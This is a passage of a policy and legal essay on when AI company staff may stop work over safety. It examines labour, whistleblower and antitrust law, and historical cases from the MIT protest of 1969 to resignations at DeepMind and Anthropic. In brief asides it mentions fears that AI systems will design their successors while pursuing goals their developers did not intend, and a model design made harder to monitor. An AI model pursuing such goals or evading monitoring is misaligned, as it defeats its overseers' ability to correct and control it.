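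The objection limits what staff may do and what they may claim. Fortune (2026) reports that one of their main concerns is that AI systems will take over the design of their successors while pursuing goals that diverge from what developers intend. Staff may know better than anyone how likely that is, but they have no special authority on how much of the risk is worth taking for better medicine. They also shouldn't use the tactics that Gourevitch permits for oppressed workers. If well-paid engineers sabotaged a training run or locked their company out of its own systems, they would be imposing their decision on everyone, and the tools they used might be dangerous in other hands. Where an elected government has considered the danger and chosen to accept it, staff should be slower to organise a stoppage, though each may still decline to do the work.

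Employees also owe their employers loyalty. Anyone who thinks commitments are binding should take this seriously, because an employment contract is a commitment too. Mira promised to do her job long before anyone asked her to sign a pledge. Where the risk is moderate, that promise is a reason to carry on, and one reason she should go to her manager first. It can't oblige her to take part in seriously endangering other people, any more than a driver's contract can oblige him to poison a river. But it affects how she should stop. She should tell her manager what she is refusing to do, hand over anything that customers' safety depends on, and keep confidential any trade secrets that have no bearing on the danger. She should also offer to take the three months unpaid.

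## How the law treats safety stoppages and ordinary strikes

Mira can tell her manager exactly what she is refusing to do, offer to take the three months unpaid, and still lose her job. Most American employees work at will, so their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Some laws forbid dismissing people for stopping work, but legislators wrote most of them with pay and working conditions in mind. As a result, workers who stop for their own benefit are often better protected than those who stop to protect the public. American labour law largely follows this pattern, but the law on wrongful dismissal partly reverses it.

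The law affects how much Mira stands to lose by stopping work and how many colleagues will dare to join her, but it doesn't affect whether she ought to stop.

### Concerted activity in the United States

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives employees the right to bargain collectively and to engage in other concerted activities for "mutual aid or protection". They have this right with or without a union. If an employer punishes them for using it, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) can order the employer to take them back and pay their lost wages.

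The Supreme Court read this right broadly in *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962). Seven non-union workers at a Baltimore machine shop went home on a bitterly cold day in January 1959 because the furnace had broken down, and the company fired them for leaving without permission. The Court held that the Act protected them even though they had made no specific demand before they left. It also declined to consider whether walking out had been reasonable. This rule can still protect small groups. In *Bethany Medical Center*, the NLRB found that non-union staff in a hospital's catheterization laboratory kept their protection after stopping work for about two hours one morning.

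The workers in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) wanted to hand out a newsletter at their plant urging colleagues to oppose a state "right-to-work" provision and to register to vote. The Court protected them too, because employees may try to improve their lot through politics as well as by confronting their employer. But it warned that at some point the connection with employees' own interests becomes too weak for the activity to be protected.

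In *Orchard Park Health Care Center, Inc. d/b/a Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), the NLRB thought two women who worked in a hot nursing home near Buffalo had passed that point. In early July 2002, the home sent four patients to hospital, at least two with symptoms of dehydration. Carol Gunnersen, a nurse, dialled the state's patient care hotline and tossed the phone to Kathleen Reed, a nursing assistant, who pretended to be a resident's relative and asked the state to investigate conditions there. The home suspended both women and then dismissed Reed.

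Three of the Board's five members decided in the home's favour. They accepted that Reed and Gunnersen had acted together, but found that they had done so for the patients, as both women had testified. The majority wrote that the Act might have protected them if they had complained that their own thirst was making them unable to care for patients. It added "we commend them for their conduct" and dismissed the complaint.

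One member of the majority, Ronald Meisburg, compared the patients' well-being to a factory's product. He reasoned that workers may care a great deal about the goods they make, but the nature of those goods is not one of their working conditions. An AI company could make the same argument about the safety of its models. The two dissenters replied that concern for patients necessarily involves a nurse's working conditions. Their argument is persuasive for people who work at the bedside, but less so for a researcher who will never meet the people her model might harm.

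The Board does protect staff when their own working conditions affect the public. In *Orchard Park* it distinguished earlier cases in which nurses complained about staffing levels and ambulance workers about inadequate equipment. More recently, a Maine hospital fired Karen-Jo Young, an activities coordinator, after she wrote to a newspaper about staff shortages. A judge ordered her reinstatement and found that the Board has "repeatedly" protected protests about staffing that affects patient care, according to the employment law firm Ogletree.

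Nadia's team could therefore improve its legal position by complaining about its workload rather than the product. Instead of "This model may endanger hospitals," the team could say "You have given us three days to do ten days' work," which is much like the nurses' complaint about staffing. Both statements are true, so the team can honestly make the second one. But the company could settle a workload dispute by giving the team less to do, which would leave the hospitals no safer.

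The ambulance workers had a further advantage because the danger to patients was also a danger to them. If they worked without the equipment the state required, they risked a lawsuit or the loss of a licence, whereas AI evaluators have no licence to lose.

### Partial strikes, supervisors and dangerous workplaces

American labour law generally doesn't protect workers who refuse some of their tasks while staying at work and drawing their pay. In *Vencare Ancillary Serv., Inc. v. NLRB*, for example, the National Labor Relations Board ruled that rehabilitation staff had not staged an unprotected "partial strike", but a federal appeals court refused to enforce the ruling.

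This rule conflicts with responsible safety stoppages, which should stop only the dangerous work. An engineer who keeps repairing the old model but refuses to train the new one has weaker protection than one who walks out entirely. The conditional pledge has the same problem, since one way to keep it is to come to work and do only safety projects. Organisers could reduce the conflict by asking only people who work entirely on the new model to stop, and asking everyone else to stay.

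Workers can also lose their protection by criticising the product. In the *Jefferson Standard* case of 1953, technicians in a dispute with their employer, a Charlotte television station, handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of its programmes without mentioning the dispute. The Supreme Court upheld their dismissal for disloyalty. People in a safety stoppage will usually want to tell outsiders that the company's product is dangerous, and they would be wise to state their demands as employees in the same leaflet.

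The Act excludes supervisors, and courts have also excluded managers who make company policy, so the people best placed to delay a release are often not covered. A supervisor is someone with authority to hire, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees, or to effectively recommend such steps, if doing so takes independent judgment. A job title doesn't determine whether someone is excluded, but Anca Dragan, a vice-president at Google, almost certainly has no right to strike under the Act, and many researchers who lead teams may not have one either.

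Under a separate provision, section 502 of the Labor Management Relations Act of 1947, employees who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" at their workplace are not on strike, so a union's promise not to strike doesn't require them to keep working. In *Gateway Coal v. United Mine Workers* (1974), Pennsylvania miners refused to work under foremen who had falsified records of the mine's airflow. The Supreme Court held that the union needed "ascertainable, objective evidence" of an abnormal danger, not just an honest fear. Without that evidence, a court could order the miners back to work while an arbitrator settled the dispute.

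Nadia has the right kind of evidence, but her office is safe, and Section 502 covers only danger where employees work. It might apply if a model could take control of machinery in the researchers' laboratory. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill them too, but Astral Codex Ten doubts that this would count as a workplace issue under labour law, because AI staff would be harmed no more than anyone else.

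The Board does not seem to have overruled *Orchard Park*. Its Republican members ruled against a hospital worker in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Labor Board Backs Hospital Firing Despite Protected Activity* (2026), but that case was about why the hospital had fired her. Andrea Roe, a radiology technician, had taken part in an organising drive. The hospital had also investigated her for opening a patient's chart, and the Board accepted that it would have fired her even if she had not taken part in the drive. The decision doesn't change which stoppages the Act protects, but it means that a protected worker can still lose if her employer has another convincing reason for firing her.

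### Refusing because of a professional code

Courts in most American states recognise some limit on dismissals that violate public policy. A lawsuit by Grace Pierce, a physician who directed medical research at Ortho Pharmaceutical, tested how far that limit protects employees who act on professional ethics. Ortho was developing a liquid diarrhoea drug, intended partly for infants, that contained a large amount of saccharin. Pierce thought it wrong to test the drug on people while saccharin's safety was in dispute. Ortho took her off the project and, as she saw it, demoted her, so she resigned and sued.

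In *Pierce v. Ortho* (1980), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that an employer may not dismiss someone for refusing to violate a clear mandate of public policy. Such a mandate usually comes from legislation, regulations or earlier court decisions, but a professional code of ethics may sometimes contain one. The court recognised that professionals have a special duty to follow their codes, and that this duty may require them to refuse work their employer assigns.

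But Pierce lost. The Hippocratic oath didn't clearly forbid the research, experts disagreed about saccharin, and Ortho couldn't begin human trials without first going to the Food and Drug Administration. The court feared chaos if a single doctor could stop a project whenever it offended her conscience. A researcher who refuses a training run whose risk is moderate and disputed would face the same objection, even if a promise to a colleague had made it wrong for her to start the run.

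A Colorado health insurer dismissed Diana Mariani, an accountant, after she complained about accounts that she believed misrepresented its finances. In *Rocky Mountain Hospital v. Mariani* (1996), the Colorado Supreme Court allowed her to sue on the basis of the accountants' rules of professional conduct. The rules, which a state board had issued under a statute, protected the public as well as the profession, and an accountant who broke them could lose her licence. The court thought it intolerable to make her choose between her professional duties and her job.

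The ACM's code is a weaker legal basis. Although it puts the public first, no legislature or public board adopted it and no licence depends on it. Its most relevant provisions are also too tentative to give a judge a clear mandate. No court ruled on the IEEE's bolder argument in the BART case, which was based on an implied term in every engineer's contract.

In California, where many AI developers work, a dismissed employee can't base her claim on a private code alone. She has to base it on a constitutional provision, a statute or a regulation. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), an inspector complained that his employer was shipping aircraft parts that had failed inspection, and the company dismissed him. The California Supreme Court let him sue because federal aviation regulations expressed a public policy in favour of safe aircraft. Nadia's situation is very similar, but until recently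 there were no such regulations on AI for her to cite.

This branch of the law favours people who act for others. A public-policy claim in California must rest on a policy that benefits the public, so an employee fired merely for asking for a raise has no such claim. If she and her colleagues had asked together, they would have a case under the National Labor Relations Act. Reed and Gunnersen were in the opposite position, and when the Board ruled against them, it pointed them toward state whistleblower law and public-policy claims.

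### British law

British law also treats strikes over workers' own conditions more favourably than other strikes. A union that calls a strike induces its members to break their contracts, and the employer can sue unless the union acted in contemplation or furtherance of a trade dispute. The dispute must relate "wholly or mainly" to matters such as pay, physical working conditions, dismissals or the allocation of work. The union must also hold a ballot and give notice.

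In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), a broadcasting union threatened to stop the FA Cup Final from reaching viewers in South Africa, as a protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute, but Lord Denning suggested that it could have become one if the union had demanded a contract term allowing its members to refuse such broadcasts. On that view, AI staff could turn a safety stoppage into a trade dispute by demanding a contractual right not to work on models that had missed their tests. But Lord Cross later said in the House of Lords that a union can't change what a dispute is really about just by asking for a new contract term.

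Teachers won a similar argument in 1993, when one of their unions boycotted national curriculum tests. Wandsworth council claimed that the union simply opposed the government's education policy. The Court of Appeal found that the dispute was mainly about the extra work the tests created, so the boycott was lawful. Google DeepMind's London staff, some of whom have sought a union, could benefit from this case if a safety problem also affected their workload.

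A different British rule covers employees who act to protect the public. Section 100 of the Employment Rights Act 1996 makes it automatically unfair to dismiss an employee mainly for taking appropriate steps to protect "himself or other persons" from a danger he reasonably believes to be serious and imminent. Mr Masiak, a restaurant chef, walked out after refusing to cook chicken that he thought unfit to eat. An employment tribunal rejected his claim because it took "other persons" to mean fellow workers. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), the appeal tribunal disagreed and held that the phrase includes the public.

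In Britain, Nadia could therefore refuse to help release a model on Friday if she reasonably believed that criminals would use it against hospitals within days. She wouldn't need a union, a ballot or a complaint about her own hours. Someone who refused to train a model that might become dangerous in two years would have difficulty showing that the danger was "imminent". The tribunal would also consider whether Nadia's refusal was appropriate, given what she knew and the advice available to her. The American workers who left their cold machine shop did not have to show that they had acted reasonably.

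### When a statute takes over a company's promise

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes part of a company's commitment legally binding. The largest frontier developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. A company may still rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so SB 53 wouldn't have prevented Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause. The law binds a company to its current framework, which may differ from the promise its staff relied on when they joined.

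The whistleblower rules in SB 53 cover employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They would protect Nadia, but probably not Owen, even though he has the same information. She could report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, to federal authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act. The rules don't cover going to a newspaper or refusing to do the dangerous work.

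An older California law, Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, may fill that last gap. It forbids employers to retaliate against any employee for refusing to take part in an activity that would violate a statute. Suppose a company's published framework requires a test before release, and a manager orders Owen to release the model without it. Because SB 53 requires the company to comply with its framework, Owen can argue that he is refusing to help break the law. A court might reject this argument, and the company could try to amend the framework first. Still, this is probably the clearest way a voluntary safety policy could give an ordinary engineer a legal right to refuse.

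New York's general whistleblower law is even more generous. It protects employees who refuse to take part in a practice they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the practice is legal. A researcher in New York who stops work alone to protect the public may therefore be better protected than one who stops alone over her own pay.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that elsewhere in the United States, ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of law, whereas the signatories of the 2024 "right to warn" letter feared dangers that weren't yet illegal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch add that retaliation is very hard to prove. In January OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave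 an unrelated reason, which she denies.

The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would deal with the first of these problems. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report that a company failed to respond properly to a specific danger. On that description, it too would protect people who speak up but wouldn't directly protect those who stop work.

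| Law | Status at the start of December 2026 | How it bears on an employee who objects |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Protects risk staff who report, and makes the published framework binding |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Sets safety duties for developers, whose New York staff can already use the state's general whistleblower law |
| Illinois's frontier safety law | Passed | Sets duties for developers that an employee could cite |
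| EU AI Act | In force for the most powerful general-purpose models, with fines possible since August 2026 | EU whistleblower rules protect people who report breaches |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending in Congress | Would protect reports of danger as well as of illegality |

The EU's AI Act also uses a voluntary commitment. A company can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and rely on it to show that it meets its duties under the Act. A company that refuses to sign has the same duties but must show compliance another way.

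Congress could still override the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a larger bill, and an attempt to attach a freeze to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 his administration asked Congress to pre-empt the state laws it considers too burdensome, according to WTOP News' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). That July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement arguing that existing federal law already overrides some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*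 (2026) points out that none of these steps is a statute.

The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, began as part of a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the draft combined a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development with published safety plans, audits every six months and protection for whistleblowers. The two sponsors then split it into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the part on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced on 23 July and sent to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. In November Trahan proposed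 letting states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Democrats will control the House from January, so her version may have the better chance.

Anthropic has circulated a draft of its own. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, says the draft would undo most of the California, Illinois and New York laws by barring states from requiring companies to publish safety plans, undergo independent evaluations or report incidents. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the relevant passage. If Congress removed California's duty to follow a published framework without replacing it, Owen could no longer argue that releasing the untested model would break the law. An equivalent federal duty would serve him just as well, because section 1102.5 also covers federal statutes.

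### Voluntary standards and negligence

A company can also face legal consequences for ignoring a standard that no statute imposes. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force through negligence law, which requires people to take reasonable care to avoid harming others. American courts often consider an industry's customs but don't treat them as decisive. In 1932, a court held a tugboat's owner negligent for not providing a working radio receiver, although most tugs lacked one. A radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved.

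A lawyer for someone harmed by an AI model could use a published standard in the same way. If other companies had promised a particular test and carried it out, that would be good evidence that the test was practical and that a careful developer would have run it. A company's own promise is evidence too, though courts don't usually treat a firm's internal rules as the legal standard of care. If they did, the firms that promised most would face the greatest liability, which would encourage others to promise less. Kierans and colleagues are right that voluntary standards can matter in court, but the term "legal force" overstates how much these standards bind a company.

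Section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, sets out a negligence rule that is closer to the lifeguard's duty. Someone who undertakes a service for another, and should recognise that it is needed to protect third parties, can be liable for physical harm if she performs it carelessly. The rule applies if her carelessness increases the danger, if she has taken over a duty owed to the third parties, or if people relied on her. An outside auditor who carelessly clears a model might be liable to people who never hired her. In practice, people harmed by the carelessness of an AI company's own evaluator would usually sue the company.

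Negligence law offers little help to an employee deciding whether to stop work. Courts normally award damages only after somebody has suffered harm, and the victim must show that the missing precaution would have prevented it. Nadia can't sue to make her manager run a skipped test, though she may persuade him by warning that skipping it could be expensive later.

### Antitrust and coordinated slowdowns

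The agreements most likely to make a slowdown effective are also the most exposed to antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. On 18 September 2026, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also known as xAI) in *Buist v. Anthropic*. They claim that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition. They want an injunction and triple damages, and hope to represent subscribers nationwide.

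According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the case rests almost entirely on public statements. Amodei published his essay on 12 September, and the heads of the other companies expressed agreement the same day. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes Amodei as writing that the government should "issue a narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety. Altman then said OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption, and his policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat this sequence as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating.

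If Altman's "we will do the same" was a promise to Anthropic, it helps the plaintiffs, because an agreement is easier to prove the more firmly the companies bound themselves to one another. The companies' best defence may be that each announced its own intentions, or that they agreed on independent evaluators but not on a pace.

AI developers may find it harder to defend an agreed slowdown by arguing that it protected the public. The engineers' society that banned competitive bidding similarly argued in 1978 that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court replied that antitrust law doesn't allow a defence based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable. CBS News reports that the *Buist* plaintiffs likewise argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing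 down on its own (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026) or to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

That last concession matters to the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier". They aren't defendants, but the plaintiffs cite their statement as an early sign of coordination. The statement asks the government to act, though, and American law gives people wide freedom to petition the government, even for measures that would reduce competition.

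AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, made the "moat-digging" remark and suspects the companies want protection from competitors. Other current and former officials, quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, think existing antitrust law already allows genuine cooperation on safety. Companies can fairly safely tell one another about a security flaw or a dangerous behaviour, and official guidance from 2014 on sharing cybersecurity threats offers a model. Agreeing on release dates or the speed of research is much riskier. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that existing statutory protections for joint research would only partly cover such an agreement. In mid-November, the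 U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection.

Congress gave workers an antitrust exemption that companies lack, so a strike is not an illegal conspiracy just because workers agree to withhold their labour. In *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), the Supreme Court said the exemption applies while a union "acts in its self-interest and does not combine with non-labor groups." A safety stoppage might fail either condition. Staff who stop work for the public's sake may not be acting in their own interest as workers, and those who coordinate with their chief executives have combined with a non-labour group. However, courts have sometimes held that the Sherman Act doesn't cover boycotts with purely political aims. In 1980, a federal appeals court protected the National Organization for Women's boycott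 of states that hadn't ratified the Equal Rights Amendment. AI staff could try to rely on that case, but because they own shares in their companies, opponents could argue that their motives were partly commercial.

### Whether scarce researchers need the law

Astral Codex Ten's November post on organising AI staff offers an answer to most of these difficulties, arguing that top researchers are so scarce that they hardly need legal protection. If a dozen of them threatened to leave, their company would want to negotiate even if the law didn't require it. They could form an informal group, without winning a union election, to demand independent evaluators, better-staffed safety teams or information about how the company allocates its computing power.

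Much of the post's account of the law is sound. Employees have rights under section 7 even without a recognised union, and many safety demands are also workplace demands. Demands about staffing are one example, as the nurses' cases show. Demands about self-improving AI are another, because a system that can do AI research threatens researchers' jobs. But a company could meet the workplace demand in the second case by guaranteeing those jobs while continuing the research.

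The post goes too far when it says that two employees standing behind a sign reading "OpenAI Safety Union" would be enough. Reed and Gunnersen also acted together, and that was not enough. The employees' purpose must concern their interests as employees, and neither can be a supervisor. The post also slightly overstates the risk of replacement when it says that a company may replace strikers and then fire them because their jobs are filled. An American employer may hire permanent replacements during a strike over pay or conditions, but the strikers normally keep a right to return when suitable vacancies open up.

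The post is broadly right that employees can strike over issues unrelated to their workplace, if they accept that the company may fire them. In 1980 American dockers refused to load cargo bound for the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan. Two years later the Supreme Court held that a federal judge couldn't order them back to work while an arbitrator considered whether they had broken their contract. In a second case it held that a related boycott by the same union was unlawful because it put pressure on businesses that had no dispute with the dockers.

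The post's most ambitious proposal is for staff at different companies to make deals with each other. Suppose OpenAI's leaders order researchers to adopt a design that makes a model harder to monitor, and say that Anthropic will otherwise do it first. OpenAI's staff could ask their counterparts at Anthropic to strike if Anthropic built it, and both groups could then refuse together. The post claims that antitrust law treats such deals more leniently than deals between companies. That is correct if the workers negotiate for themselves over something connected with their jobs. The post concedes that its example may be borderline legal, especially if the deal looked like a discreet arrangement between the two chief executives.

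Scarcity protects some researchers more than others. A company that would hesitate to lose a dozen leading researchers may have little trouble replacing one evaluator who won't sign a report, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October shows that specialist knowledge doesn't always prevent dismissal. The protection also may not last, since according to the post, AI could begin to make researchers obsolete as soon as next year.

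The post is optimistic about testing the limits of the law because a court case might not end before human-level AI arrives and would bring good publicity in the meantime. This may be a reasonable gamble for a researcher with several million dollars in savings. But the colleague she recruits may depend on his job for his visa, and should be told about *Orchard Park* before he agrees to walk out.

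## How researchers have acted on pledges, from 1969 to 2026

Scientists and engineers refused work on moral grounds long before large AI models existed. Some promised one another to stop, while others only asked an employer to change its plans.

### Scientists before AI

On 4 March 1969, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) stopped work for a day to protest the military uses of science. Graduate students helped to start the protest, and about fifty faculty members signed a statement supporting it. The United States was fighting in Vietnam, and the protesters wanted to turn research away from weapons and toward social and environmental problems. They spent most of the day at public talks and had not pledged to stop work for any longer. They appealed to the responsibility that comes with scientific knowledge, which is close to a professional duty, but they didn't rely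 on any professional code.

The protest led to a lasting organisation, the Union of Concerned Scientists. The protest's effect on weapons research is harder to see. MIT gave up its missile guidance laboratory in 1973, but only after much angrier protests, and the laboratory continued the same kind of work independently.

Biologists went further in July 1974, when eleven scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter about recombinant DNA, the new technique of joining genes from different organisms. They feared that some of the resulting bacteria might escape and spread disease. They pledged to put off two kinds of experiment and asked colleagues around the world to do the same. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

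By most accounts, scientists kept to this moratorium until February 1975, when participants in a conference at Asilomar in California agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the risk. The following year, the US government issued safety guidelines for the research it funded. The signers appealed to their responsibility as scientists, and several were postponing experiments they wanted to do. But they lost only a few months, few laboratories could yet do the work, and hardly anyone had a product to sell. The moratorium may also have been unnecessary. James Watson, one of the eleven signers, later decided the fears had been greatly exaggerated.

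In 1985 physicists and engineers began signing a personal pledge not to seek or accept money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shield the United States from nuclear missiles. By mid-1986 several thousand faculty members and graduate students had signed, including more than half the faculty in many leading physics departments. They argued that the shield could not protect the population and would speed up the arms race, appealing to technical judgment and conscience more than to a professional code.

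Signing the pledge meant giving up real money for a laser physicist, but probably not for a cosmologist. Nobody seems to have checked systematically whether signers kept their word, and the programme still had plenty of applicants who could replace the labour they withheld. But the signers also wanted to deny the programme their universities' good name, which its officials hoped would impress Congress. A physicist from elsewhere couldn't lend it the reputation of a department that had refused. Congress gave the programme less than Reagan asked for, and the United States never built the shield he described. The cost, the technical difficulties and the end of the Cold War probably mattered more than the pledge did.

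### Google and military work

AI researchers used reputation similarly in April 2018. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) describes how 50 of them pledged to boycott KAIST, a South Korean research university, because they feared that one of its centres was helping an arms company develop autonomous weapons. KAIST soon said it would not work on such weapons. The pledge required very little of the signers, and the university could end the boycott with a public assurance.

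That same month, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, under which the company supplied the Pentagon with AI to analyse drone footage. The letter demanded that the company stop, and most of the employees made no pledge of their own. About a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons. Bloomberg reported at the time that nine engineers had also refused to build a security feature Google needed for sensitive government work, and the company postponed it. This is perhaps the closest the industry has come to a successful safety stoppage, although it concerned military contracts rather than the risk of losing control of AI.

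Google employees won a pledge on weapons from the company, but Google removed it from its principles in February 2025. By then Palantir had taken over Maven, according to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon put its AI to "any lawful use" in classified work.

An older promise did not hold either. Lovely writes that when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed that no military would ever use the laboratory's technology and that an ethics board would oversee any human-level AI. The board met once. Unlike most safety commitments, this promise had identifiable promisees who had accepted it, but they were DeepMind's founders. One of them, Demis Hassabis, helped announce the change to Google's principles in 2025, citing the geopolitical situation. People whom military AI might harm had no say in whether the founders held Google to the promise.

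Protest had also become riskier by then. In April 2024 Google employees held sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google fired about 28 people that week, and a workers' group puts the eventual total at about 50, according to HR NEWS. The company said everyone it dismissed had been directly involved in disrupting its offices. Some of the fired workers said many of them had never gone inside. They complained to the National Labor Relations Board, which has not publicly reported an outcome, and Google kept the contract.

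### The OpenAI letter of November 2023

The most effective threat to stop work at an AI company was over the dismissal of a chief executive, not a safety rule. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, and warned that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, 95% of staff signed. Altman was back within days, so nobody had to carry out the threat.

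Signing was unusually safe because Microsoft had offered everyone jobs. Many employees also stood to gain from a planned share sale that Altman's departure put at risk. Signers accused the board of damaging the company's mission, but did not appeal to a professional duty or to a promise OpenAI had made to the public.

Several staff known for their concern about safety appear not to have signed, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike, although Leike called on the board to resign. Leike co-led the Superalignment team, to which OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power. He resigned in May 2024, complaining that the team had been struggling to get enough. Employees had shown six months earlier that they could reverse a board decision, but there is no sign that they threatened to leave over the broken promise to Leike's team.

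Organised staff can therefore weaken a safeguard as well as strengthen one. OpenAI's board belonged to a nonprofit whose stated purpose was to benefit humanity, and only the board could remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Whether or not the board judged Altman correctly, its successors knew that staff might organise against them too if they tried to remove him.

### The DeepMind union and Sofia Liguori

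DeepMind's British staff voted to unionise in spring 2026, the first employees of a frontier AI company to do so, according to Lovely. Their reasons included the Israeli military's use of Google's technology and the coming deal with the Pentagon. Letters from Google employees, including one that more than 600 signed in April, did not prevent the deal, IPS Journal reports.

The spring vote did not oblige Google to negotiate. After months of talks, two unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that can order a binding ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that a union official told WIRED that management had treated the talks as box-ticking. It also reports a DeepMind spokesperson's reply that the company had listened to supporters and opponents and acted in good faith throughout. It puts the number of eligible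 staff at about 1,000, while Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) gives 1,200. The ballot had not taken place when Steinhorn wrote on 1 December.

Organisers want their agreement with Google to include a right to refuse, on ethical grounds, projects such as technology that would let governments automate killing. If they win it, an engineer could refuse such work without breaking her contract, but the right alone would not oblige her to. The organisers have not asked anyone to promise to use the right.

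Sofia Liguori, an Italian engineer in London, was one of the organisers. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 and used AI to route electricity more efficiently through power grids. The day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, she began what she called a personal sick-out, using sick leave and holiday to stay away from work, according to HR NEWS. She resigned in October and told an interviewer that staff should have gone on strike that year. She objected to military use of AI, and considers talk of rogue AI a distraction from what executives choose to do with the technology now.

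Liguori's sick-out didn't directly remove any danger, because improving power grids doesn't kill anyone. She objected to helping the company at all. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, reports a similar view from Hasan Ibraheem, a former Google engineer. Ibraheem thinks that anyone who works for a company complicit in serious wrongs shares in the complicity, even if they never work on weapons. Abdalla likens this to the conclusion of Chan, who wrote as a computer science student, though Chan's example of an obligation is narrower. He thinks he must not build AI that enables genocide, but he considers choosing the research that does the most good an aspiration. The general duty not to endanger people supports Chan's obligation more clearly than Liguori's position, which requires the further claim that her work on grids helped the military work,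 perhaps by making DeepMind look benevolent. She did say that she could no longer promote AI for humanity's benefit while ignoring what her company was doing.

Liguori also took a legal risk by explaining why she resigned. Her contract barred her from criticising Google for life, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag*. Andreas Kirsch, a senior researcher who had also resigned over military work, published the same clause. Dozens of current staff then protested on an internal forum. Google told staff that it would not enforce the clause against people who left, and it removed the lifetime ban from new contracts but did not change existing ones. The two resignations are not known to have changed Google's military policy, but they made it somewhat easier for others to speak out.

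### Jacob Coxon and the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September over the race toward self-improving systems, not over military work. In his farewell post he wrote that staff at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while staff at Anthropic understood the danger but were trying to get there first anyway. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes his appeal to other researchers to "take this moment to call for different conditions". He had not pledged to leave, and he didn't cite a code. In a New York Times article republished by The Irish Times, he described the decision as "mostly a gradual emotional thing", which suggests that he acted from conscience.

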